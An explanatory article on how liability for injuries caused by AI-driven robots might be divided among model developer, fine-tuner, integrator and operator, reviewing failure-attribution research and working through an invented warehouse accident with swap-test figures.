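# Who Is Responsible When an AI-Driven Robot Causes Harm: Dividing Cause and Liability Among Model Developer, Fine-Tuner, Integrator and Operator

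## Which layers and which companies stand behind a robot's movement?

Liability for AI-driven robots concerns who must pay when a robot that runs on a learned model injures someone or damages something. Most robots still repeat movements that a person programmed in advance, or follow a person who steers them remotely, as Parada (2026) of Google DeepMind notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. When such a machine hits a worker, the companies that might be liable are usually its maker, the firm that programmed and installed it, and the firm that used it. A newer kind of robot runs on a general AI model, and more companies affect what it does. One trains the model, another trains it further for a particular job, a third builds it into a machine, and a fourth gives the robot instructions in ordinary language. A single movement can depend on all four companies, and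 each can blame the others for the harm it causes.

### From a sentence to the motors

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are a good example because the company distributes several of the layers separately. Parada (2026) introduced the newest version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026. Google DeepMind describes it on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page as able to control anything from tabletop robots to full humanoids. The previous generation, Gemini Robotics 2, came out in July 2026 as three models: a planner, a large model that moves the robot, and a smaller one that does the same while running on the robot itself. In one demonstration that Parada describes, a person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik, to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and sets it down. The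 person doesn't specify any joint, speed or path, so the software has to supply them all.

The lowest layer is the base model, which a developer trains on broad data before anyone adapts it to a particular robot or job. According to its model card (the data sheet a developer publishes with a model), the July planner builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). The base model supplies general knowledge, such as what a watering can looks like. *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) examined how far such knowledge goes before any training on robot movements. Gemini 2.0 could mark the handle of a mug as the place where a person would grasp it and sketch a rough path for a gripper, but it could not plan a complex motion such as one around obstacles.

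A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns this knowledge into motion by converting camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The small version described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) also takes in numbers for the robot's own posture, and it outputs only numbers. Google DeepMind trained it on images, text and recordings of robots' sensors and actions. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only once somebody acts on it. With a VLA, nobody has to act on the output before the robot moves, so any safeguard between a bad output and a person's body has to be another part of the machine.

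Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In 2025 the Gemini Robotics Team taught its VLA new short tasks with as few as 100 demonstrations. Parada writes that the on-device model of July 2026 adapts to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. As the hours per task increased, Google DeepMind measured a rise in success from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on the SO101, a robot new to the model, and from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on the Dexmate, where about one attempt in four still failed. So a company with a few hundred recordings and no laboratory can change how a robot moves. It may change more than it meant to, because a model that learns to imitate recordings can copy the speed of the movements as well as the task.

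The prompt is the written instructions the model receives when it runs, and it does not change the model's weights. A standing prompt accompanies every task ("handle glass slowly"), while a single command sets one task ("put the can in the bin"). Anyone with access to the settings can rewrite a standing prompt in a minute. Filters that look for harmful wording offer little protection. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-driven machines, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction without explicitly harmful language can still lead to a dangerous movement, because checking the words does not show whether the movement is physically safe.

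The next layer is the controller, the software that turns the model's output into motor commands and enforces limits on speed, force and distance. Controllers vary in how much checking they do. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), another survey, lists a system called CORE that marks out safety regions from camera images and filters the control commands accordingly. Safety Chip, also listed there, works one step earlier. It compares proposed actions with rules about what may happen and when, blocks violations and prompts the model again. A controller can therefore turn a dangerous output into a harmless movement, but it can also let that output through if its limits are wrong.

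Safety functions are the parts of the machine whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The usual example is stopping when a person comes near, which a laser scanner connected to the drives can do on a conventional robot without any learned model. Learned models can now do something similar. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the same ability in version 1.5 is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An integrator who relies on the model instead of a scanner has therefore moved a safety function into a layer that its maker has declined to guarantee.

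The planner's timing errors are another reason for caution. In Hansen and Xu's tests, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average when locating key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. An arm moving at one metre per second covers nearly a metre in that time, although the tests covered task progress, not people stepping into the way.

### Planner with skills, or one network

In the planner design, one model works out the steps and calls separate skills to carry them out. Hansen and Xu explain that developers using Gemini Robotics ER 2 declare each skill, such as a VLA or a navigation program, as a tool and stream video, sound or text into the planner. In their demonstration, the planner fetches a snack with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, by calling Spot's existing functions for walking and moving its arm. Because the planner outputs text, an investigator with the logs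 can read which skills it called and in what order.

In the other design, a single VLA turns the images and the instruction directly into movement, with no readable step in between. The Gemini Robotics Team presented both designs in 2025: a reasoning model that could operate a robot by writing program code, and a VLA that controlled it directly. The July 2026 release combines them by letting the planner call a VLA as one of its skills. The log of such a robot may contain a call to pick up the can and then only numbers for the movement itself, even if the robot drops the can on someone's foot.

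The planner design is attractive to an injured person's lawyer because each call is a place where a company could have installed a check. ETA, a system listed in *Towards Agentic Robots*, holds commands at such a check and returns a record of what the robot then did. Parada describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests among other things whether the planner refuses unsafe calls. The design also adds a component that can be wrong. When Hansen and Xu had the planner sort video frames into five bands of task progress, it did better than competing models but chose the right band only 57.4 per cent of the time. The design may also add another company, since the planner can hand the movement to any VLA, including one from a different supplier.

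### Who supplies what

| Layer | What it contributes | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | General knowledge of objects, language and scenes | Model developer |
| Vision-language-action model | Movements in answer to images and instructions | Model developer, sometimes the robot's maker |
| Fine-tuning | Skill and style for one robot or job | Specialist firm, robot maker or user |
| Prompt | Standing rules and single tasks | Integrator and operator |
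| Controller | Motor commands; limits on speed, force and distance | Robot maker or integrator |
| Safety functions | Stopping or slowing to protect people | Component makers; the integrator selects and sets them |

The integrator is the company that combines model, controller and hardware into a working robot. The operator is the organisation that uses the robot (the EU's AI Act calls it the deployer). One company can fill several of these roles. In the Spot demonstration, Google trained the planner and connected it to another company's robot, so it was both developer and integrator. A warehouse firm is fine-tuner, integrator and operator if it downloads a model, trains it on its own recordings, installs it on a robot arm and uses the arm.

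Feng and colleagues instead divide the machine into four engineering layers: the physical parts, the operating system and communications, the algorithms that perceive and decide, and the cloud services that hold data and deliver updates. The third layer alone can include work by a developer, a fine-tuner and an integrator. Feng and colleagues also observe that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. Identifying the faulty layer is therefore not enough to identify the responsible company.

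Developers try to define where their role ends. In the planner's model card, Google DeepMind forbids using it for safety-critical work, which includes any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, that covers many robots heavy enough to hurt someone. Yet Parada presents the same family of models as a step towards machines that work alongside humans. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a worker injured by the robot has not agreed to either.

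A better argument for the developer comes from *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a model's risks can change once it has a body, that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that managing these risks takes several companies along the supply chain. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, so the conclusion suits their employer, but it also fits the technical record. Google DeepMind tested the on-device model mainly on standing two-armed robots and excluded the risks of mobile machines from that evaluation. It recommends surrounding the model with a reasoning model, low-level controllers and hardware-specific safety mechanisms, most of which others will have to build. The argument does not show that developers can foresee no risks, and a robot arm moving fast near a person is one of the easiest to foresee.

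### An invented accident

The following accident, its companies and its numbers are invented. A worker bends into a warehouse aisle where a robot is working. The robot does not stop or slow down enough, and it hits the worker. The damage comes to 1,000,000 euros.

Four companies contributed to the robot's movement. The developer published the base model, a general vision-language-action (VLA) model. The fine-tuner trained it on recordings of fast handling. The integrator built the robot and set the controller's speed limit for moving near people too high. The operator used a standing prompt to instruct the robot to clear the aisle without stopping.

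Each party can offer a defense. The developer never saw the warehouse. The fine-tuner delivered the speed customers pay for and relied on the controller to slow the robot near people. The integrator did not expect anyone to forbid the robot from stopping. The operator wrote an instruction about clearing aisles and assumed, as most people would, that an industrial machine stops for a person whatever its instructions are.

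### Causing harm and being liable for it

Courts usually begin with the but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. They imagine changing only one fact, such as lowering the speed limit or deleting the words "without stopping", and ask whether the robot would still have hit the worker. This test alone is too broad, because the worker's bending down and decision to come in that day are also but-for causes of the accident. It can also be too narrow. If two faults would each have been enough to produce the collision, removing either one would not have prevented it, so neither counts as a but-for cause.

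Liability, the legal obligation to pay, requires more than causation. Where it depends on fault, which English and American lawyers call negligence, the injured person must show that a company had a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached this duty by doing less than a reasonable company would have done, and that the breach caused the damage. The civil codes of continental Europe arrange these elements differently but also generally require fault, damage and a causal link. In the warehouse example, the integrator is the easy case because the limit it set is meant to protect people near the robot. The fine-tuner's case is harder because using recordings of fast handling is unobjectionable for a robot behind a fence, and careless only if the fine-tuner knew or should have known that people would be close by.

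Carelessness leads to liability in negligence only if it caused the harm. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, an English case of 1968, a casualty doctor declined to see a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The court held that the doctor had been careless but that the hospital was not liable, because treatment would have come too late to save him. The warehouse operator could try the same defence by arguing that the robot would have hit the worker under any prompt.

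Strict liability is a duty to compensate that does not depend on carelessness. For robots, its main form is product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product however careful it was. The injured person still has to show that the defect caused the injury. A company can also be liable for what others do. If an employee of the operator carelessly typed the standing prompt as part of the job, the operator is generally liable, even if no manager read it.

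By rerunning the movement with a lower speed limit, engineers may be able to show that the lower limit would have prevented the worker's injury. They cannot show this way that the original limit was too high, because that judgment requires a standard. Such a standard exists for contact between robots and people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, tabulates the force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate, according to Feng and colleagues. It is much harder to say what the equivalent table would be for a set of training recordings or a sentence in a prompt.

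## At which stage did the action go wrong?

To rerun a robot's movement with one thing changed, engineers need to know what the software did the first time. Robotics researchers have methods for finding out, which they developed to improve robots rather than to settle claims. They divide an action into stages and assign the failure to one of them. Perception turns camera images into a description of the scene, and memory stores what the robot has seen and done. Planning sets out the steps or the route. Decision picks the next action, and execution is the physical movement. Researchers draw the boundaries between stages differently and use different rules for choosing the faulty one, so they can assign the same accident to different stages.

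### What has to be on record

Reviewers need to see what each stage passed to the next. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated household robots using the video of each failed run, the planner's history, the robot's states and the positions of the objects. The object positions came from the simulator, which always has them. In a warehouse, the worker's position would have to come from fixed cameras or a laser scanner.

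Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, also tested a physical robot and replayed synchronised logs and videos from several angles. Synchronisation matters because if the camera and motor log timestamps differ by a tenth of a second, the position of an arm moving at one metre per second is uncertain by ten centimetres when the worker comes into view.

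Researchers running an experiment choose the software and know which version is running. Accident investigators can't assume they know this, because the developer may have sent an update or the operator may have rewritten the prompt shortly before the accident. An accident record therefore needs more detail than a laboratory log, including the software version and prompt in use at the time.

| Record | What it can settle after the warehouse accident |
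|---|---|
| Versions and settings of the model and the controller | Whether the robot ran what each company delivered, and which speed limit applied |
| Standing prompt and single commands, with the time of each change | Whether the words "without stopping" were in force |
| Camera images and other sensor readings | Whether the worker was in view, and from when |
| Intermediate outputs, such as plans, skill calls and detected objects | Whether any stage registered a person |
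| The model's movement output | How fast a movement the model asked for |
| Motor commands, and each time the controller slowed, stopped or overruled the model | Whether the controller reduced the speed, and by how much |
| Measured positions and speeds | Whether the robot did what the commands required |

To show where an action went wrong, a robot's log has to record the model's output and the motor commands separately. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) recorded images, instructions and low-level commands while people steered a cheap robot arm to produce training data. Those three items are sensible for training, but after an accident nobody could tell from them alone whether the controller had let a movement through unchanged or slowed it down. Whether the law requires anyone to keep all these records is a separate question.

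### The first output that the next stage cannot use

*NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot arm that works from generated video. For each step, a video model produces several clips of a human hand doing the job, and a checker picks a plausible one. Other modules estimate depth in the clip, track the object through it in three dimensions and convert the object's path into a path for the gripper. Fu and colleagues recorded each module's separate output. They assign a failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. If a distorted depth estimate leads the tracker to produce a useless path, they assign the failure to depth estimation rather than to the tracker.

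They applied this rule to three tabletop tasks with ten attempts each. The failure rate was 20.0 per cent for object tracking, 12.9 per cent for depth estimation, 6.7 per cent for calibration of the generated hand, 5.9 per cent for grasping, and 1.2 per cent each for choosing the clip and checking the result. Each figure is a module's own failure rate, not its share of all failures.

Video generation had a failure rate of zero, partly because Fu and colleagues counted it as failed only when every clip in a batch was physically impossible. They defined failure this way because a checker removes the bad clips. On a harder assembly task, only 17 of 64 clips were feasible in one layout and 16 of 40 in another. The checker depends on images that trace the object's motion. Without them, it picked a feasible clip 42.4 per cent of the time instead of 98.8 per cent.

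So a supplier can deliver a poor component and still have a clean record, as long as another company's filter catches the mistakes. The rule works well for deciding what to repair next, which is what Fu and colleagues wanted it for, but it gives much weaker evidence of who delivered good work.

### The earliest error that made the difference

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanTest, a method that adds a rerun. CanTest examines software agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes, for example from the kitchen to the living room. It first compares the output of each stage with a reference answer. The reference for perception comes from an image-labelling model, and the reference for planning comes from a navigation program that has the whole map. The reference for memory is a list of what the agent has already passed, and the reference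 for decision is the agent's own plan.

An error (C, t) in this scheme means that capability C gave a wrong output at time t. CanTest replaces that output with the reference answer, keeps everything before t unchanged, and reruns the rest. If the original run failed and the new one succeeds, the error led to the failure. When several errors pass this test, CanTest picks the earliest. The replacement test is very close to the but-for test in law, with the advantage that a computer can actually make the change.

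Chen and colleagues checked the reference answers by using them to repair failures in three navigation agents. Between 81.30 and 96.69 per cent of the repairs worked, with the best results for decision errors. The figure should be near 100, because CanTest only identifies an error as the source if correcting it works. Some reruns may turn out differently the second time. If so, a single rerun would be weak evidence in court, and investigators should repeat it many times.

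CanTest corrects one output at a time, so, like the but-for test, it finds no source when two errors were each enough to cause the failure. It also needs a simulator and a reference answer. The reference answer is easy to compute for the shortest route through a house, but for movement beside a bending worker it depends on a safety standard.

Wang and colleagues use a version without reruns. Their reviewers mark each error and blame the earliest one that blocks the task and that the robot does not recover from within its next three attempts at replanning. If a robot fails to pick up a cup but still makes the motions of placing it, the reviewers blame the grasp. The simulated robot failed in 81 of 100 household runs. The reviewers traced 21.0 per cent of these failures to planning, 25.9 per cent to navigation and the position of the robot's base, and 53.1 per cent to handling objects.

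The team then improved the system at each of these points and repeated the same 100 runs, and successes rose from 19 to 47. Of the 38 runs that had originally failed at planning or navigation, 21 now succeeded. Another 12, almost a third, got past the early error but then failed at handling objects, which revealed a further weakness. An investigator who stops at the earliest error will miss that weakness, and the company responsible for it will not learn of it until the next accident.

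### Seeing correctly and moving correctly

A third approach compares perception and action without establishing which came first. In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven fairly small vision-language models on navigation past obstacles. They recorded whether a model named the type of obstacle correctly and whether its proposed movement reached the goal without a collision, which gives four possible combinations. The table shows results for three of the models, as percentages of runs.

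| Model | Both right | Named right, moved wrong | Named wrong, moved right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8 | 23.3 | 8.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 16.4 | 33.2 | 21.4 |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 34.2 |

Hu and colleagues warn that the four groups do not fully separate the causes of failure, so the second column can't be read simply as planning failures, or the last as perception failures. Their results support this warning. Qwen3-VL-8B moved successfully about 64 per cent of the time when it named the obstacle correctly and about 61 per cent when it named it wrongly. For the other six models, the gap was never more than seven percentage points, and one of them moved slightly better when it named the obstacle wrongly.

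The names these models gave the obstacle had little to do with how they moved around it, so a robot's text output may be poor evidence of its reasoning. A log entry such as "person ahead" doesn't prove that the model took the person into account when it moved, and a missing entry doesn't prove that it failed to register the person. Newer and larger models may connect their descriptions and movements better, but an investigator would have to test this for the model in question.

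### How far reviewers agree

Even with complete records, someone has to apply the rule to each failed run. Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Codex, diagnose every failed run three times, and human reviewers then checked its diagnoses against the recordings. To test how stable the results were, three reviewers independently sorted 30 failed runs into planning, navigation and handling failures, and all three agreed on 26 of them.

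With eleven narrower labels and a new sample, the reviewers agreed unanimously on 24 of 30 runs. They did not know which version of the system they were looking at, and the majority's choice matched the original label in 27 of the 30. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but it was lower for the failures that most resemble an accident. The two labels that mention collisions covered five runs, and the reviewers were unanimous on only three, though five runs are too few to prove anything. These reviewers were applying one written rule and had no money at stake, so experts hired by four opposing companies would probably agree less.

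Software can take over part of the checking. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a model to judge plans and executed steps separately. To get enough examples of failure, they spoiled successful runs, for instance by deleting a step from the plan or making the gripper miss. On robot recordings outside its training data, Guardian judged plans correctly in 70 to 89 per cent of cases and executed steps in 77 to 86 per cent.

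Guardian is useful for searching months of logs for suspicious runs, but it reports that a plan or step failed without tracing the failure back through earlier stages. It also evaluates a step from images taken before and after it, so a robot that knocks someone over on the way and then puts the box in the right place could pass.

### One network without stages

All these rules are easiest to apply when the software has separate parts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the boundaries between perception, planning and control blur in a single vision-language-action model. A reviewer can see where the arm missed the sponge, but not whether the network misjudged the distance or judged it correctly and moved badly, because that information is hidden in the weights.

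Their study shows how this limits the labels. The team compared four models on tasks such as cleaning a dish and unzipping a bag, and assigned each of 180 failures to its earliest causal error. About 75 per cent were what they call task-level failures, including missed or poor grasps (32 per cent), badly timed releases (18 per cent) and gradual drift from the intended path (15 per cent). The other 25 per cent were model-level failures, such as perception errors.

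The first group mostly describes what the arm did, and the second describes why. Zhang and colleagues trace many bad grasps to errors in locating objects and to noise in the depth sensors, so a "grasp error" may well have been a perception error. We therefore can't conclude from the 75 per cent figure that perception was sound in three quarters of the failures. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that in many scenes it is hard to identify a single root cause.

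In one failure that Zhang and colleagues describe, a robot told to put the sponge into the pot started cleaning the dish instead. They attribute this to habits from the training data, which would suggest that whoever chose that data was responsible. But the stage label, a failure to follow instructions, sounds more like a problem with the person who gave them.

The failure labels overlap in Yu and Qiu's 320 trials of four models on their robot arm. They write that each failed trial receives one main failure type, but their percentages for one model, ACT, add up to about 300 because they count nearly every failed run as an unstable grasp, a repeated loop and a mismatch between what the robot assumed and what had happened. All three descriptions may be accurate, but the percentages can't be used as shares of the blame.

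### A failed task is not an injury

Most of this research is about why robots fail to finish their tasks. But the robot in the warehouse may have hit the worker and then cleared the aisle as instructed. By the usual measure, task completion, that run would count as a success, so there would be no failure to assign to any stage.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The smallest model in Hu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rarely reached the goal when controlling a four-legged robot, so by that measure it looks like one of the worst of the seven models. But it avoided collisions in 98.3 per cent of those runs, more than any other model, apparently because it was so cautious. An investigator must therefore define the failure as harmful contact with a person before using any of the rules. Wang and colleagues' recovery rule also needs changing, because a robot cannot undo an injury at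 its next attempt.

Timing also rules out some explanations. In the system that Wang and colleagues studied, the planner hands control to the vision-language-action model for 350 steps at a time. At the training recordings' rate of 20 steps per second, the planner would not check the scene again for more than 17 seconds. If a worker leans in during that time, the planner cannot react. The fault, if there is one, lies in the decision to let the model run that long without a check, and no stage in the log corresponds to that decision.

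### The rules in the warehouse aisle

Suppose the warehouse record is complete. The worker appears in the camera images before the contact. The model outputs a fast movement, and the controller checks the speed against its limit and allows the movement.

Under the NovaPlan rule, no stage went wrong, because the model could use the images, the controller could use the model's output, and the motors could follow the controller's commands. To find the stage at fault, the investigator has to look for the first unsafe output instead of the first unusable one. That output is the model's fast movement, so the suspects are the developer and the fine-tuner, whose work is in the same set of weights.

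CanTest produces the same result by a different method. Suppose reruns show that either a slower output from the model or a properly limited command from the integrator's controller would have prevented the injury. Both errors qualify, but the model's comes first, perhaps by a few milliseconds, so the integrator escapes blame even though its speed limit was meant to catch this kind of movement. The problem is worse because CanTest counts a decision as correct if it follows the plan, and by that standard a controller that passes on a dangerous command unchanged has made no error.

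If the model outputs only numbers, investigators cannot compare its perception with its action, because there is no statement about the worker to check. They could show the model the same images afterwards and ask it to describe them, but given Hu and colleagues' results, the answer would be weak evidence.

The operator's position is the oddest, because it depends on whether the investigator counts the operator's standing prompt as a stage. Chen and colleagues take the instruction as given and look for errors in how the agent carries it out, so a dangerous prompt is never a candidate. If the investigator adds the prompt as a stage, it comes before all the others, and the earliest-error rule blames the operator whenever a better prompt would have prevented the injury.

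CanTest identifies a set of errors whose correction would have prevented the failure, then picks the earliest. After an accident, investigators should use the same method but report the whole set, add the prompt and the settings to it, and note which later check should have caught each error. The integrator has a duty to limit speed near people whether its controller runs before or after the model.

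## Was it the base model, the fine-tuning, the prompt or the controller?

CanTest corrects one output at one moment. To compare companies, investigators instead have to replace everything one company supplied. In a swap test, they rebuild the accident in a simulator, replace one layer of the software with a reference version, and replay the scene many times. If the robot then hits the worker much less often, the original version of that layer contributed to the collisions.

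### Eight versions of the warehouse robot

In the warehouse example, the reference fine-tuning uses recordings of handling at ordinary speed, the reference prompt omits the words "without stopping", and the reference controller has a correct speed limit near people. The base model stays the same. Two versions of each of the other three layers make eight possible robots. Engineers replay the accident 1,000 times with each robot, slightly varying the worker's timing and the sensor noise. The accident and the counts are invented.

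| Fine-tuning | Prompt | Controller setting | Collisions per 1,000 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | Reference | 20 |
| Accident | Reference | Reference | 100 |
| Reference | Accident | Reference | 60 |
| Reference | Reference | Accident | 40 |
| Accident | Accident | Reference | 300 |
| Accident | Reference | Accident | 200 |
| Reference | Accident | Accident | 100 |
| Accident | Accident | Accident | 800 |

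With the accident versions of the fine-tuning, prompt and controller setting all in place, the robot hits the worker in 800 of 1,000 replays. Restoring only the reference fine-tuning cuts this to 100, which is 700 fewer collisions. Restoring only the prompt removes 600, and restoring only the controller setting removes 500. These reductions add up to 1,800, which is more than the original 800 collisions.

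The total is too high because many collisions needed several faults at once, and each of these collisions counts towards every repair that would have prevented it. Suppose the engineers use the same 1,000 variations for all eight robots. At most 100 of the 800 collisions still happen with the new fine-tuning, 200 with the new prompt and 300 with the new controller setting. Even if these are all different collisions, they add up to only 600, so any of the three repairs would have prevented the other 200 on its own.

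The numbers are much smaller when a single fault is added to the safe robot. The fast recordings alone add 80 collisions, the prompt 40 and the controller setting 20. These total 140, far short of the 780 that separate the safest robot from the one in the accident. The fine-tuner's lawyer will quote the 80, and the other companies' lawyers will quote the 700 collisions removed by repairing the fast recordings. Both figures are correct, but the 700 is closer to the but-for test because it starts from the robot that hit the worker. Repairing any one of the three faults removes more than half of the 800 collisions, so on these counts each fault was more likely than not a but-for cause. Turning the counts into shares that add up to the whole requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

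Even the safest robot hits the worker 20 times in 1,000 replays. The base model may be responsible for some of these collisions, and in others the worker may have moved too suddenly for any robot to stop. The faulty controller setting alone raises the count to 40 in the same number of replays, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 35.

### Fair replays

Even without the repair, the robot misses the worker in 200 of 1,000 replays, so some collision-free runs after the repair would have happened anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses this problem in tests of software agents that do office work. It restores the exact state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action and lets the same agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times as a placebo and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the replaced action.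 Before changing anything, it checks that the replay reproduces every recorded observation exactly. Exact reproduction is easy in a simulated office but much harder when a gripper touches boxes.

*CALVIN-MAX* (2026) uses a similar procedure for simulated robot arms. It repeats the recorded actions up to the moment of the change and saves the model's internal state, including queued movements. It also includes control runs in which nothing changes.

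The result of a swap test can depend on when engineers make the swap. If they switch to the slower fine-tuning only when the worker appears, the robot is already moving fast, and the test understates the fine-tuner's contribution. If they switch at the start of the shift, the robot may be in another aisle when the worker bends down. The companies' experts should agree on the timing before anyone sees results.

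They should also agree on which simulator to use, or preferably on two. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) creates examples of robot failure by disturbing successful runs, and keeps an example only if two different simulators give it the same label. Simulators that are learned models are riskier. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes such models as insensitive to failure. Even after extra training on failed runs, one of them gave failures and successes scores only 0.004 apart. A swap test in a simulator like that could find no component at fault even when one was.

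### Two causes that hide each other

In the warehouse, the single repairs add up to too much, but single repairs can also add up to too little, as Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) found in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* They tested two VLA models on simulated tasks, with 2,500 attempts each, and changed the conditions around the robot instead of its software. They added poor light, a shifted camera view, blur, fog and other disturbances, alone and in combination.

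When poor light and a shifted view occurred together, correcting the light alone lowered the estimated risk of failure for one model, OpenVLA, by 0.04, correcting the view alone lowered it by 0.19, and correcting both lowered it by 0.86. Either disturbance was nearly enough to make the task fail, so removing only one helped little. Investigators who restore one layer at a time could likewise clear two faulty layers, so they need all eight robots. The other model, π0.5, was mainly sensitive to blur, and the effects of its disturbances mostly added up, so results for one robot model may not hold for another.

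Asking an AI model to apportion blame from footage is unreliable. Sobolewski and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 models score each disturbance's responsibility from the images, and the errors were about three times those of their own method. In a test where a real robot arm had to put a cube in a bowl, an easily visible distracting object raised the failure rate by only 0.04, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored its responsibility at 0.35.

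### Prompt and controller

The prompt is the easiest layer to replace because it is only text. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how hostile instructions can steer robot models into unsafe actions, so investigators still have to find out who wrote the original prompt. They also have to choose the replacement wording. Adding "stop for people" may give a better result than deleting "without stopping", but the operator's lawyer will prefer the deletion because it makes the original prompt look less important.

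A controller setting is also quick to change, but the boundary of this layer is not obvious. Many VLA models output numbers on a standard scale, which are then converted into physical movements using a separate record of statistics. For example, an output of 0.5 means half a metre per second if the record gives a range of zero to one metre per second, but one metre per second if the range is zero to two.

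Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, replayed recorded movements in simulation after swapping this record for one from a related set of tasks. Successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2 out of 28, although the weights and the numbers on the standard scale stayed the same. A check of the weights would therefore have found nothing wrong. Partial changes towards the wrong record reduced successes to 17, then 7, then 0. Because the replayed movements were fixed, they could not adjust to the error, but a model that watches the scene might correct some of it.

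A swap test should therefore exchange the conversion record separately from the fine-tuned model. The statistics usually come from training data, which suggests the fine-tuner is responsible for errors in them, but the integrator may have loaded the wrong file. If investigators swap the record and the model together, they may blame the fine-tuner for the integrator's mistake.

### Why the base model is hardest to isolate

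All eight warehouse robots share one base model, so the table cannot show what the developer contributed. Adding a second base model would raise the number of robots to sixteen and take far more work than adding a second prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one base model, and engineers generally cannot transfer those adjustments to another. They have to repeat the fine-tuning on the second model with the fine-tuner's recordings and settings, ideally several times, because training results vary by chance.

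Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with nine base models in *VLM4VLA*. They gave each model the same small add-on for producing movements, trained it on the same robot data and tested it in simulation. Two of their tests, Calvin and Simpler, show that the choice of replacement can reverse the verdict. In Calvin, the robot receives five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. In Simpler, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

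| Base model | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | Simpler (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Paligemma-1 | 3.51 | 55.3 |
| KosMos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0 |

Suppose the robot under investigation uses Paligemma-1 as its base model. Replacing Paligemma-1 with KosMos-2 makes the robot worse on the Calvin benchmark and better on the Simpler benchmark, and replacing it with Qwen3VL-2B does the opposite. An expert can therefore make Paligemma-1 look good or bad by choosing the replacement and the benchmark.

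The ranking of base models also depends on the other layers. *FASTer* (2025) compared base models using two methods of encoding movements as symbols. InternVL3.5-2B scored lowest with one method (79.35) and highest with the other (96.65). On real robots, *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) found that only one of three base models, PaliGemma2, had any success at folding shirts, while Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks.

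A better base model can help. *VLA Foundry* (2026) reports that a robot model built on Qwen3-VL beat the team's earlier model by more than 20 percentage points, though the two models also differed in other ways.

Fine-tuning can also hide differences between the underlying designs. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) connected the same base model to the movement network in two ways. The two robots scored 79.5 and 64.9 per cent with the base model's weights fixed, but 90.9 and 90.8 per cent after full fine-tuning. If the final robots behave alike, their behaviour gives little evidence of how they differed before fine-tuning.

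One could avoid choosing a replacement by comparing the robot with one that has no base model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that performance collapsed on the Calvin and Simpler benchmarks when they trained from scratch. A warehouse robot that hardly works would rarely hit anyone, so by this comparison the base model is a but-for cause of almost every collision, as well as of all the boxes the robot moves.

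A fairer reference would be the developer's own model with the alleged fault corrected, for example by training it further to slow down near people. But the developer may be the only party able to build this version, and it has little reason to.

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate, without retraining, how one stage of training affected a model's performance. The effect is the final model's performance minus the performance it would have had without that stage. Their method uses a log of the training run to estimate what the weights would have been without the stage, by calculating how each change to the weights affected the later ones.

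In three-stage tests on face photographs, online comments and chest X-rays, the correlations between the estimates and the results of actual retraining ranged from 0.55 to 0.98. The possible error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows a stage. This is a problem for investigating a base model, because its training comes first. The method also needs detailed logs that the developer may not have kept, and it is not yet known whether it works for very large models.

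### From a movement back to the recordings

Other methods trace behaviour to individual training examples. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one example had counted slightly less in training. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training example z on a behaviour z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

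L is the model's error, and the gradient ∇L is how that error changes as the weights change. The Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the average training error curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. A recording gets a high score if training on it pushed the weights in a direction that makes the fast movement more likely.

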